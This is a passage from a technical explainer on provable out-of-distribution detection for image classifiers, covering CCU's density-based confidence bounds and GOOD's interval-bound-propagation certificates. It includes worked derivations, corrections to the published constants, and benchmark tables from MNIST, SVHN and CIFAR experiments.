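r ≤ (A/β) · exp(−D²/(2σ²) + d(z, ν)²/(2θ²))

The paper defines the out-component as the one with the smallest contribution, though its proof uses the largest. Either choice is valid because no single term exceeds the sum.

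The triangle inequality now removes the distance to ν. Writing m = d(μ, ν), it gives d(z, ν) ≤ D + m. The condition (K − 1) r/λ ≤ ε then follows if

D²/(2σ²) − (D + m)²/(2θ²) ≥ L

This is a quadratic inequality in D. Expanding the square turns it into

aD² − bD − c ≥ L, with a = 1/(2σ²) − 1/(2θ²), b = m/θ² and c = m²/(2θ²)

The coefficient a is positive because θ > σ, and it simplifies to Δ/(2θ²). The inequality holds for every D at or beyond the larger root:

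D ≥ b/(2a) + √(b²/(4a²) + (c + L)/a)

The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so it is enough that D ≥ b/a + √(c/a) + √(L/a). Substituting the coefficients gives

b/a = 2m/Δ, √(c/a) = m/√Δ, √(L/a) = θ √(2/Δ) · √L

The final step relates D to the training data. Applying the triangle inequality again gives D ≥ d(z, x*) − d(x*, μ), so the theorem's condition makes D large enough.

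### Two slips in the printed bound

The last term of the paper's condition has θ/√Δ where the derivation gives θ√(2/Δ). The proof works out b/a and √(c/a) but skips the steps for √(L/a), where it loses a factor of √2. The theorem in the main text also omits λ from the logarithm, while the appendix version includes it. This makes no difference with λ = 1, as in the experiments, but with λ = 0.01 the logarithm would be too small by log 100 ≈ 4.6.

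The missing √2 matters even in a small example. The example has two classes, one component in each mixture, σ = 1, θ = 2, both weights equal to 1, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, with both centres and one training point at 0. Then Δ = 3 and L = log 10 ≈ 2.30, and the first two terms of the condition are zero. The theorem should guarantee a confidence of at most (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55.

| | Distance from the training point | Density ratio r | Highest possible confidence |
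|---|---|---|---|
| Printed constant | 1.75 | 0.316 | 0.62 |
| Corrected constant | 2.48 | 0.100 | 0.545 |

At the printed distance, a network whose softmax output is close to 1 still has a confidence of 0.62, so the theorem is false as printed. The corrected distance satisfies the bound, with a confidence of 0.545, which is slightly below 0.55 because the proof dropped a denominator.

The limit is unaffected, since a larger constant only moves the boundary outwards. Under the doubling rule, Δ is at least 3, and the bracket [2/Δ + 1/√Δ] is at most 1.25. The factor θ√(2/Δ) is at most 1.64σ. There are finitely many components and training points, so a single radius works for all inputs:

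R = max d(x_i, μ_j) + 1.25 · max d(μ_j, ν_l) + 1.64 · max σ_j · √L_max

where L_max is L with the smallest of the weights β_l. CCU therefore has a distance bound for every τ above 1/K, which is stronger than a ray limit. The same holds for Euclidean distance after multiplying R by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of C. None of this depends on how well the training went. It requires only that the final out-components are wider than the final in-components.

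### How far "far" is

The size of R depends heavily on the number of input dimensions. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Consider a ten-class model with one normalized Gaussian in each mixture, a shared centre, σ = 1, θ = 2, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The wider Gaussian spreads its unit mass over a larger volume, so its peak is lower by a factor of 2^784. Hence

L = log 90 + 784 · log 2 ≈ 4.5 + 543.4 = 547.9

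and the guarantee starts at a distance of 2 · √(2/3) · √547.9 ≈ 38.2 from the centre. A typical sample from the in-component lies at a distance of √784 = 28. Between 28 and 38 there is a wide shell with almost no in-distribution data in which the theorem gives no protection.

The weight w on the network's output drops abruptly at the edge of this shell, from above 0.999999 at a distance of 37.5 to below 0.00001 at 38.5. Reducing the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore moves the boundary only from 38.2 to 38.4. The boundary lies so far out because of the term 784 · log 2, which depends only on the dimension and the ratio of the widths.

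A smaller ratio would bring the guarantee closer to the data in this example. With θ = 1.1, the boundary is at about 30.2. But the centres coincide here, and in a trained model they won't. The bracket that multiplies d(μ, ν) is 11.7 for θ = 1.1 and 1.24 for θ = 2, so centres 5 apart would add 58.5 to the required distance with θ = 1.1 and 6.2 with θ = 2. Meinke and Hein don't explain the factor of two, but it is a reasonable compromise between these two effects.

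The theorem doesn't establish whether any valid image is that far from the data, but the ball certificates below show that uniform noise usually is.

### Other ways to change the far field

A Bayesian treatment of the network's weights gives a weaker result. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) puts an approximate Gaussian distribution over all the weights or only those of the last layer, and proves that confidence far from the data approaches a limit below 1, which depends on the covariance of the weights.

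With two classes, the difference between the logits far out on a ray is roughly t · g, where t is the distance and g is a slope. If g is uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, then as t grows the softmax output averaged over g approaches the probability that g is positive, which is 84%. An ordinary network with a fixed slope of 1 would approach 100%. The uncertainty grows in proportion to the logit, so it keeps lowering confidence however large t gets, but 84% is still far from the 50% that CCU would approach.

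Meinke and colleagues later obtained a limit of 1/K for ProoD without a density model, by using negative weights in the output layer of a separate detector.

### Certificates for balls

The densities also give a certificate around a single point x₀. Here the ball contains all inputs x with d(x, x₀) ≤ R, where R now stands for the radius of the ball. In pixel space it is an ellipsoid, long in the directions in which the training images vary a lot and thin in the others. Corollary 3.1 of Meinke and Hein bounds the confidence over the whole ball:

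Conf(x) ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K b/λ) / (1 + b/λ)

b = Σ_j α_j exp(−max{d(x₀, μ_j) − R, 0}² / (2σ_j²)) / Σ_l β_l exp(−(d(x₀, ν_l) + R)² / (2θ_l²))

The proof uses the triangle inequality. An input x in the ball can be at most R closer to an in-centre than x₀ is, and its distance cannot be negative, so the numerator of b is an upper bound on p_in throughout the ball. The input can be at most R farther from an out-centre than x₀ is, so the denominator is a lower bound on p_out. So p_in(x)/p_out(x) ≤ b, and the bound on the confidence increases with this ratio.

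To find the largest ball with a given certificate, write the desired confidence as v/K, with v between 1 and K. Setting the bound equal to v/K and solving for b gives

b(R) = λ (v − 1)/(K − v)

Since b increases with R, there is at most one solution. Bisection finds it by starting with one radius that is small enough and one that is too large, then repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the solution. A solution exists only if b(0) is below the target, so the certificate must already hold at x₀ itself.

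For example, in the two-class model from the table above, an input at distance 10 from the shared centre and a target of 0.55 give v = 1.1, and b must not exceed 0.111. A radius of 0 passes and a radius of 5 fails, so bisection tries 2.5, which passes, then 3.75, which fails, then 3.125, which just fails. It converges to about 3.12.

The true radius in this example is 7.58, because the confidence stays at or below 0.55 at distances of at least 2.42 from the centre. The corollary gives a smaller radius because its bound allows for an input moving 3.12 towards the in-centre and 3.12 away from the out-centre at the same time, which is impossible when the two centres coincide. Meinke and Hein acknowledge that the bound is tight only for very special arrangements of the centres.

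The corollary uses only one fact about the network, that its probabilities are at most 1, so the certificate takes little compute and holds for any architecture. But the certificate does not get tighter when the network itself gives a nearly uniform output throughout the ball.

### The test on noise images

Meinke and Hein tested the ball certificates on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each dataset they drew 200 images of uniform noise and computed the largest ball around each on which CCU's confidence is provably at most 1.1/K, which is 11% for the datasets with ten classes and 1.1% for CIFAR-100. Such a ball existed for every noise image. They then searched inside these balls with the PGD attack described earlier for OE and ACET, running it against ten methods, including CCU. The attack kept its images inside both the ellipsoid and the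 valid pixel range.

Apart from CCU, OE, ACET and the plain network, the methods were:

- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at test time and uses the variance of the outputs as its score
- evidential deep learning, which replaces the softmax layer and the loss
- deep ensembles, which average five adversarially trained networks
- a classifier trained for low confidence on images from a generative adversarial network (GAN)
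- ODIN, which combines a temperature with a small change to the input
- a Mahalanobis detector, which measures distances to the classes in the network's feature space

The success rates, again judged against the in-distribution median, were as follows, in percent:

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, evidential, ensemble, ODIN, Mahalanobis, OE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
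| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| GAN-trained | 43.5 | 99.0 | 0 | 100 | 89.5 |
| ACET | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| CCU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these methods distinguish ordinary noise images from in-distribution images well. On CIFAR-10, the AUC on uniform noise was 96.8% for the plain network, 98.8% for ODIN and OE, and 100% for the Mahalanobis detector. After the attack, the AUC was 0% for all four.

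CCU's zeros follow from the way the test was built, because the test uses balls on which CCU has a certificate and takes their shape from CCU's own distance. A result for ACET shows how much the shape matters. Meinke and Hein also trained a version of ACET on attacked uniform noise, with l∞ balls of radius 0.3. The attack succeeded against this version in 95.5% of cases on SVHN, 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100, although one would expect it to do better on noise than the version trained on natural images. Their explanation is that the test's ellipsoids are large and overlap little with the l∞ balls, so the training covered the wrong region.

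Large balls might contain real digits or photographs, and the attack sometimes ended quite far from the original noise image. Meinke and Hein therefore checked all training and test images of each dataset against the 200 balls and found none inside. No MNIST or FashionMNIST test image could have been in a ball, since CCU's lowest confidence on them was 33.1% and 28.8%, respectively, well above the certified 11%.

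On the other three datasets some test images did have a confidence below 1.1/K: 20 on SVHN, 529 on CIFAR-10 and 130 on CIFAR-100. These cases limit what the certificates can prove about detection. If the worst confidence in every ball were exactly 1.1/K, the AUC would equal the share of test images above that value:

| Dataset | Test images below 1.1/K | Certified AUC | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
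| SVHN | 0.08% | 99.92% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.29% | 94.71% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.30% | 98.70% | 100% |

The certified AUC is a guaranteed AUC in the sense used earlier, except that the radius varies between noise images. The attack never found a confidence above the lowest one on the test set (10.01% on CIFAR-10), so the true worst-case AUC may well be close to 100%. Meinke and Hein write that the certified figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 beat every other method's result under attack, but their own results contradict this for CIFAR-10, where ACET scored 99.9%.

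The 529 CIFAR-10 images are also a drawback of the method, since CCU treats about one real test photograph in nineteen almost as if it were noise. The classifier's test error rises only slightly, from 5.6% for the plain network to 5.8%, because those photographs keep their predicted labels.

### Why the certificates fail for l∞ balls

Most research on adversarial attacks uses l∞ balls instead of ellipsoids. A CCU certificate covers an l∞ ball of radius ε if the ellipsoid is large enough to contain it. Let n be the number of input dimensions and c_min the smallest eigenvalue of C. For any two images,

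d(x, y) ≤ ‖x − y‖₂ / √c_min ≤ √(n/c_min) · ‖x − y‖∞

so the corollary must hold with R = ε · √(n/c_min). Bitterwolf and colleagues, who made this conversion for their comparison with GOOD, print the largest eigenvalue of C where the formula needs the largest eigenvalue of its inverse, which is 1/c_min. The difference is easy to see when every eigenvalue of C is 0.0001. A step of 0.01 along one direction then has length 1 under d, but the printed formula would allow it a length of only 0.0001. Their remark that the eigenvalue is fairly high because C is ill-conditioned fits the inverse, so this is probably a misprint and not an error in their computation.

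The required ellipsoid is very large. For MNIST with ε = 0.3, R is 28 · 0.3/√c_min = 8.4/√c_min. A pixel value between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the largest eigenvalue of C is at most 784 · 0.25 = 196. If the smallest eigenvalue is at its floor of one millionth of the largest, √c_min is at most 0.014 and R is at least 600. Training images typically lie within about 28 of their mean under the same distance. The cube has short sides, but its corners extend in the directions where the ellipsoid is thin, so an ellipsoid that contains them also extends very far in every other direction.

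Bitterwolf and colleagues retrained CCU with their own architecture and data augmentation and computed these certificates for radii of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.03 on SVHN and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. The guaranteed AUC was 0 on every set of outliers. Even on uniform noise, the certified confidence bounds exceeded the highest confidence on the in-distribution test set. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the noise result to a mismatch between the two shapes, not a weakness of the classifier. This fits the results of their attacks, under which CCU's AUC on uniform noise was 100% for all three datasets.

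### Why the certificates fail near the data

A tighter conversion would not make the certificates useful on photographs. Even for a ball of radius 0, the corollary's bound depends only on the ratio of the two densities at x₀. If the in-density is much higher than the out-density there, the bound is close to 100%, whatever the network outputs. The 784-dimensional example suggests that intermediate cases are rare, since the ratio goes from one extreme to the other over a short distance. For a CIFAR-10 model, Bitterwolf and colleagues single out CIFAR-100 as too close to the in-distribution for meaningful bounds.

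In that region CCU relies on its network, which has had no more protection against attacks than an OE network. On the chimpanzee photograph, CCU became overconfident within a radius of 0.01, just as OE did. The adversarial AUCs that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured show the same pattern across datasets:

| Classifier and radius | Outliers | OE | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | EMNIST letters | 50.9 | 3.1 |
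| MNIST, 0.3 | FashionMNIST | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 11.0 | 23.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | SVHN | 3.7 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | Classroom photographs | 20.0 | 38.2 |

An attack lowered this CCU model's AUC on CIFAR-100 photographs from 93.0% to 23.3%, so no certification method could prove a worst-case AUC above 23.3%.

A later Tübingen dissertation, *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), compares an approach with these properties to a second one. The first is easy to train, works with any architecture and provably has low confidence very far from the data, but its certificates cover only very specific perturbations of outliers that are very easy to recognise. The second handles the usual perturbations and much harder outliers, but it heavily restricts the architecture and gives no guarantee far from the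 data. It derives its certificates from the network's own logits, using interval bounds on every neuron that hold throughout a ball around the outlier.

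## Interval bounds on confidence in a ball around an outlier

Bitterwolf and colleagues presented GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) at NeurIPS 2020. Unlike CCU, GOOD bounds the network's own logits over every image in an l∞ ball around an outlier, and trains the network so that the resulting bound on confidence is low. It computes the logit bounds with interval bound propagation (IBP), which earlier researchers had used to prove that small changes to an in-distribution image cannot alter its predicted class.

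### Passing intervals through a network

For every unit in the network, IBP computes a lower limit lo and an upper limit hi that hold for all images in the ball. At the input, the limits for a pixel with value x are x − ε and x + ε, cut off at 0 and 1, so with ε = 0.3 a black pixel ranges from 0 to 0.3.

An affine layer computes Wx + b. Each output is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and the inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits. Write W⁺ for the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for W with its positive entries set to zero. The limits after the layer are

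hi′ = W⁺ hi + W⁻ lo + b

lo′ = W⁺ lo + W⁻ hi + b

The output of a ReLU never falls as its input rises, so if the input lies between lo and hi, the output lies between max(0, lo) and max(0, hi). Applying this rule and the one for linear layers, layer by layer, gives bounds on every unit up to the logits.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its midpoint m and its radius r instead:

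m′ = Wm + b, r′ = |W| r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This gives the same limits with two matrix multiplications instead of four, so bounding a whole ball costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network. The formula for r′ also exposes the method's weakness. Every weight enters with its absolute value, so the uncertainties from different inputs always add up, even where their true effects would cancel.

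The limits are always valid because no step discards a value that a unit can take. But they can include values that no image in the ball produces, which makes the final bound on confidence higher than necessary.

### Bounding the difference between two logits

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two logits:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

f₁ = 2h₁ + h₂, f₂ = h₂

At the input (0.5, 0.5), h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 0.5, so both logits are 0.5 and the confidence is 50%, the minimum for two classes. For a ball of radius 0.1 around this input, IBP gives these limits:

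| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| h₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| f₁ | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| f₂ | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The obvious bound on the confidence sets f₁ to its upper limit and f₂ to its lower limit. The difference is then 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the confidence is at most 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.690. This bound is valid but loose, because it uses h₂ = 0.7 in the first logit and h₂ = 0.3 in the second, and h₂ can't have both values at the same input.

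Subtracting f₂ from f₁ before bounding removes the contradiction. The difference f₁ − f₂ equals 2h₁, which is at most 0.4, so the confidence is at most 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)) = 0.599. The bound is exact for this network because the input (0.6, 0.4), which lies in the ball, reaches that confidence.

For a general network, let w_k be the row of the last weight matrix that belongs to class k, let b_k be its offset, and let lo and hi be the limits of the last hidden layer. The upper bound on f_k − f_l over the ball is

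D_kl = (w_k − w_l)⁺ hi + (w_k − w_l)⁻ lo + b_k − b_l

D_kl is never larger than the bound from separate logits. Only hidden units whose weights in the two rows have the same sign reduce the bound, each by the smaller of its two absolute weights times the width of its interval. In the example, h₂ has weight 1 in both rows and an interval of width 0.4, so it accounts for the whole reduction from 0.8 to 0.4.

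Gowal and colleagues had used the same shortcut to certify classification, which requires only the K − 1 differences between the correct class and each wrong one. An outlier has no correct class, and any class might receive high confidence somewhere in the ball, so GOOD needs D_kl for all K² pairs. With ten classes that is 100 differences, ten of which compare a class with itself and are zero.

### From the differences to a certificate

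The confidence is the largest over k of 1/Σ_l exp(f_l − f_k). Throughout the ball, f_l − f_k is at least −D_kl, so each term of the sum is at least exp(−D_kl). The certificate for an outlier z is therefore

u(z) = max over k of 1/Σ_l exp(−D_kl)

In the example, the bound for class 1 is 0.599. For class 2, the difference f₂ − f₁ = −2h₁ is at most 0, so the bound is 0.5. The certificate is the larger of the two, 0.599. With more than two classes, the formula has another source of slack. The differences between class k and the other classes may reach their maxima at different images, but the sum uses all the maxima at once.

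Bitterwolf and colleagues use this formula for all the GOOD certificates they report, including the 22.7% for the chimpanzee photograph. They train with a cruder bound.

### The training loss

Minimising log u(z) directly causes numerical problems early in training, when the values of D_kl are very large. If D_kl is 50 for every other class l, each exponential is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the sum rounds to 1 and the certificate stays at 100%. A small improvement in the differences then does not change the computed loss.

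The training bound replaces every term of the sum by the smallest one. Since there are K terms,

u(z) ≤ (1/K) exp(M), where M is the largest of all the D_kl

In the example, M is 0.4 and the bound is 0.5 · exp(0.4) = 0.746, worse than either of the earlier ones. With ten classes, it exceeds 100% once M is above log 10 ≈ 2.3. The two bounds are close when all the differences are small. Bitterwolf and colleagues write that they are often close because one term dominates the sum, but a dominant term makes them differ more. The gap doesn't matter much for training, since both bounds have the same minimum, 1/K, which they reach when the logits are provably equal throughout the ball.

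Even M can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss, particularly on SVHN and CIFAR-10. GOOD therefore takes a logarithm:

L(z; ε) = log(M²/2 + 1)

For small M, the loss is approximately M²/2, a smooth penalty that remains useful late in training, when most bounds are already low. For large M, it grows very slowly. At M = 1,000 the loss is 13.1, compared with 500,000 for M²/2. The slope of the loss with respect to M never exceeds 0.71 and is only 0.002 at M = 1,000, so an outlier with a very high bound cannot dominate a batch.

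The full objective is the average cross-entropy on labelled in-distribution images plus κ times the average of L(z; ε) over training outliers, with κ = 0.3 for MNIST and κ = 1 for SVHN and CIFAR-10. The outliers are 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, so many that training typically uses each one only once. This gives the network little chance to obtain low certificates by memorising individual outliers.

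### Why training can collapse, and how a gradual start prevents it

The loss L(z; ε) has its minimum of 0 when the network's output is uniform everywhere in the ball. A network that gives uniform output for every input achieves this for all outliers, but its classification loss is log 10 ≈ 2.3 on ten classes. If M is around 1,000 at the start, each outlier has a loss of 13.1, so training can reduce the total loss quickly by making the network do this. This is consistent with the collapse to uniform predictions described earlier. The network probably fails to recover because of its ReLUs. If all units of some hidden layer are off for every input, no gradient reaches the weights below that layer, and the classification loss can no longer change them.

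Raising ε gradually from zero avoids the large initial bounds. At ε = 0 every interval has zero width, D_kl is the exact difference between two logits, and the loss penalizes high confidence only at the outlier itself, much as in Outlier Exposure. As ε grows, the intervals widen gradually, so training can adjust the weights before the bounds become very large. Raising κ at the same time gives the classification loss more influence in the early epochs, when the network is still learning the classes.

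For MNIST, the first two of 420 epochs use only the classification loss. κ then rises to 0.3 over the next 100 epochs, and ε rises to 0.3 between epochs 10 and 130. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that larger values of κ made training unstable at this radius without improving the validation results. For SVHN, they started from a network they had already trained with CEDA, the baseline that minimises the log confidence on outliers. Training lasts 900 epochs, with ε reaching its final value of 0.03 at epoch 204 and κ reaching 1 at epoch 298. Gowal and colleagues had earlier found that ε must start at zero and rise slowly in certified classification.

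### Certifying only the easier outliers

Some training outliers, such as the dog photographs left in 80 Million Tiny Images when the in-distribution is CIFAR-10, cannot have a low certified bound on confidence without harming the classifier. A quantile version of GOOD therefore exempts the hardest outliers in each batch from certification. It computes L(z; ε) for every outlier and applies this loss only to the share q with the lowest values. The rest get L(z; 0), which penalizes high confidence at z but not elsewhere in the ball around it.

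The subscript in names such as GOOD₆₀ gives this share as a percentage. A batch contains 128 outliers, so GOOD₆₀ certifies 76 of them and applies the plain loss to the other 52. GOOD₁₀₀ certifies all of them, and GOOD₀ certifies none, which makes it a variant of Outlier Exposure. Training re-sorts the outliers in every batch using the current network, so nobody has to label the difficult ones in advance. Near the end of training, some of the exempted images for a CIFAR-10 classifier showed objects from CIFAR-10 classes. For an MNIST classifier, the exempted images tended to be dark, and for an SVHN classifier they tended to contain few objects.

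On MNIST and SVHN, exempting outliers brings little benefit. The AUCs on two sets of outliers that the networks had not seen in training were, in percent:

| Model | MNIST vs. FashionMNIST: clean | Guaranteed | SVHN vs. CIFAR-100: clean | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₀ | 99.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GOOD₂₀ | 99.8 | 9.7 | 99.8 | 24.4 |
| GOOD₄₀ | 99.8 | 29.1 | 99.5 | 46.0 |
| GOOD₆₀ | 99.9 | 42.0 | 99.4 | 67.4 |
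| GOOD₈₀ | 99.8 | 55.5 | 100.0 | 87.7 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 100.0 | 78.0 | 99.6 | 97.3 |

For digits and house numbers, the guaranteed AUC rises steadily with the certified share and the clean AUC hardly moves. These images look very different from most of the training outliers, so few outliers conflict with the classes. On CIFAR-10 outliers do conflict with the classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues prefer GOOD₈₀, the model that produced the chimpanzee certificate.

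### Guarantees on MNIST and SVHN

All the test outliers below come from sets that GOOD did not use in training. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN. The last column gives the AUC of Outlier Exposure (OE) under attack at the same radius.

| In-distribution | Outliers | GOOD₁₀₀ clean | GOOD₁₀₀ adversarial | GOOD₁₀₀ guaranteed | OE adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
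| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in grey | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 92.4 |
| MNIST | notMNIST (printed letters) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 96.8 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 100.0 | 96.5 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| MNIST | EMNIST (handwritten letters) | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 | 50.9 |
| MNIST | Omniglot (hand-drawn characters) | 98.6 | 50.7 | 1.8 | 51.0 |
| SVHN | Uniform noise | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.2 |
| SVHN | Classroom photographs | 99.9 | 99.2 | 98.9 | 77.3 |
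| SVHN | ImageNet photographs | 99.8 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 72.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 62.5 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 99.6 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 60.2 |
| SVHN | Smooth noise | 96.7 | 77.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 |

Where GOOD's guaranteed AUC is higher than OE's adversarial AUC, GOOD's worst case must be better than OE's, however strong future attacks on GOOD are. This holds for every SVHN row. The comparison is slightly inexact because the attacks used at most 1,000 images per set, while the certificates cover the full test sets.

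For SVHN, GOOD's guaranteed and adversarial AUCs are within half a point of each other on every out-of-distribution set except smooth noise, so the true worst-case AUC on those sets is known to within half a point. The certificates are also low, averaging 16.7% on CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with an average confidence of 91.5% on house numbers. Smooth noise is harder, which Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest may be because house numbers are also smooth images.

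The MNIST results are more mixed. The certificates are close to perfect on noise, photographs and printed letters, but on FashionMNIST the guaranteed 78.0% is only slightly above OE's 76.8% under attack and is below CEDA's 82.1%. Bitterwolf and colleagues write that EMNIST is the only exception to their claim of being provably better than both baselines, but by their own figures the claim also fails against CEDA on FashionMNIST.

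### Handwritten letters

GOOD₁₀₀, a digit classifier trained without EMNIST letters, separates unperturbed letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0%, which Bitterwolf and colleagues believed to be the best result at the time. Its average confidence is 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, compared with 75.0% on letters for ACET, 87.9% for OE and 91.5% for a plain network. In one set of sample images, the plain network and OE classified a handwritten "h" with 100% confidence and ACET with 98.4%, while GOOD₁₀₀ had the minimum confidence of 10%.

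GOOD₁₀₀ has high average confidence mostly on the letters "i" and "l", which often look like a 1. But it has low confidence on "o", which people often cannot distinguish from a zero, and surprisingly high confidence on "y". Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the network relies on different features than people do.

These results are for unperturbed letters. At a radius of 0.3, the guaranteed AUC is 3.3%, and the certified upper bound on confidence averages 99.2%, which is too high to be useful for most letters. Slack in IBP may explain part of this, but not all of it, because attacks lowered the AUC to 53.8%. The worst case is therefore at best close to chance, and the evidence does not show that GOOD is more robust than OE on letters. Certifying fewer outliers doesn't solve the problem, since no GOOD model has a guaranteed AUC above 5.6% on EMNIST.

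GOOD fails on both sets of handwriting, EMNIST and Omniglot, although its guarantee on printed letters is 99.3%. The handwriting has the same thin strokes as MNIST digits, and the network probably needs to respond strongly to those strokes to recognise digits. A change of 0.3 per pixel can also greatly strengthen or weaken a stroke. The training outliers were mostly photographs, so they would have given the network little training on such strokes.

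### Where interval bounds are loose

In the small network, the certificate of 0.599 was exact only because there was a single hidden layer before the logits. Suppose we add a second hidden layer with units g₁ = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(h₂), and use g₁ and g₂ as the logits. The network still computes the same function, because neither 2h₁ + h₂ nor h₂ can be negative. But IBP now passes the intervals [0.3, 1.1] and [0.3, 0.7] to the last layer. Subtracting the logits first no longer helps, because g₁ and g₂ are different units, and the certificate rises to 0.690.

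The interval for g₁ is itself too wide. Its upper limit of 1.1 requires h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0.7 at the same input, but they reach these values only at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) respectively. The true maximum is 0.9. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes the general problem to ignored dependencies between a layer's inputs. Solving an optimisation problem for each unit can account for these dependencies and tighten the limits.

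ReLUs that may be either on or off loosen the bounds further. The input of h₁ ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 and its output from 0 to 0.2. The box formed by these ranges includes an input of −0.2 with an output of 0.2, which is impossible. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) illustrates that the smallest convex region containing the true input-output pairs is tighter than the box. Here that region is a triangle with corners at (−0.2, 0), (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2), which allows only an output of 0 at an input of −0.2.

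*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how much interval bounds loosen over many layers. Its theory covers networks without ReLUs, where the output is a product of weight matrices applied to the input. For two layers and a ball of radius ε, the exact radius of the output interval is |W₂W₁| ε, while IBP gives |W₂| |W₁| ε. The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel.

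They define tightness as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius, so a tightness of 1 means the IBP radius is exact. For two layers with random initial weights and 500 units between them, tightness is about 0.056. It falls exponentially with depth. By their theorem, it is below 0.0002 for six layers with 500 units in each hidden layer, so the IBP radius is more than 5,000 times the exact radius.

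Because of this slack, the IBP bound can be 100% even when a network's confidence is low. When trained on MNIST, GOOD₀ has an average confidence of 10.0% on uniform noise, and the attacks did not reduce its AUC of 100%, but its average IBP bound on the same noise is 100.0%. GOOD₂₀, trained to certify only a fifth of the outliers, has an average bound of 10.0%. Both networks seem to behave equally well on noise, but IBP can certify low confidence only for GOOD₂₀.

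### Why training makes the bounds tight

Since the loss includes the IBP bounds, training can reduce it by lowering the true maximum confidence or by changing the weights so that the intervals accumulate less slack. Gowal and colleagues checked the second effect in certified classification. They trained with IBP and then ran a much slower, nearly exact verifier on the same networks. The two methods certified almost the same share of images:

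| Dataset and radius | Error rate IBP cannot rule out | Error rate the slower verifier cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

The largest gap, of about six points, is at a small radius on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own measure, tightness. On a small CIFAR-10 network, tightness was 0.001 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.007 at 8/255 after ordinary adversarial training, compared with 0.803 and 0.977 after IBP training. For networks without ReLUs, they also prove that, under certain conditions, a small gradient step that reduces the gap between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss does not lower tightness and generally raises it.

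Making IBP tight restricts the weights and can reduce accuracy. In a two-layer network without ReLUs, IBP is exact only if, for every input-output pair, the contributions through all the hidden units have the same sign. With ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, at most 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix can then be chosen freely. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy was 81.2% with adversarial training and 63.0% with IBP training at the smaller radius, and 69.3% and 42.2% at the larger.

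GOOD largely avoids this drawback, probably because it certifies a different property. An in-distribution certificate needs the network to keep classifying a dog as a dog everywhere in the ball, while a certificate around an outlier needs a constant output, which a network can produce by turning off all the units in some layer. The upper bounds of those units are then zero, so the intervals have zero width from that layer on, and no particular pattern of signs is needed. Consistent with this, Bitterwolf and colleagues observed that most outliers for their MNIST models lie in regions where the output is completely flat. Handwritten letters are an exception, because the network can't turn off the units that respond to strokes without losing the ability to recognize digits.

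In certified classification, training with IBP has mostly given better results than training with more precise bounding methods. Mao and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work, that more precise bounds lead to harder optimisation problems.

### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

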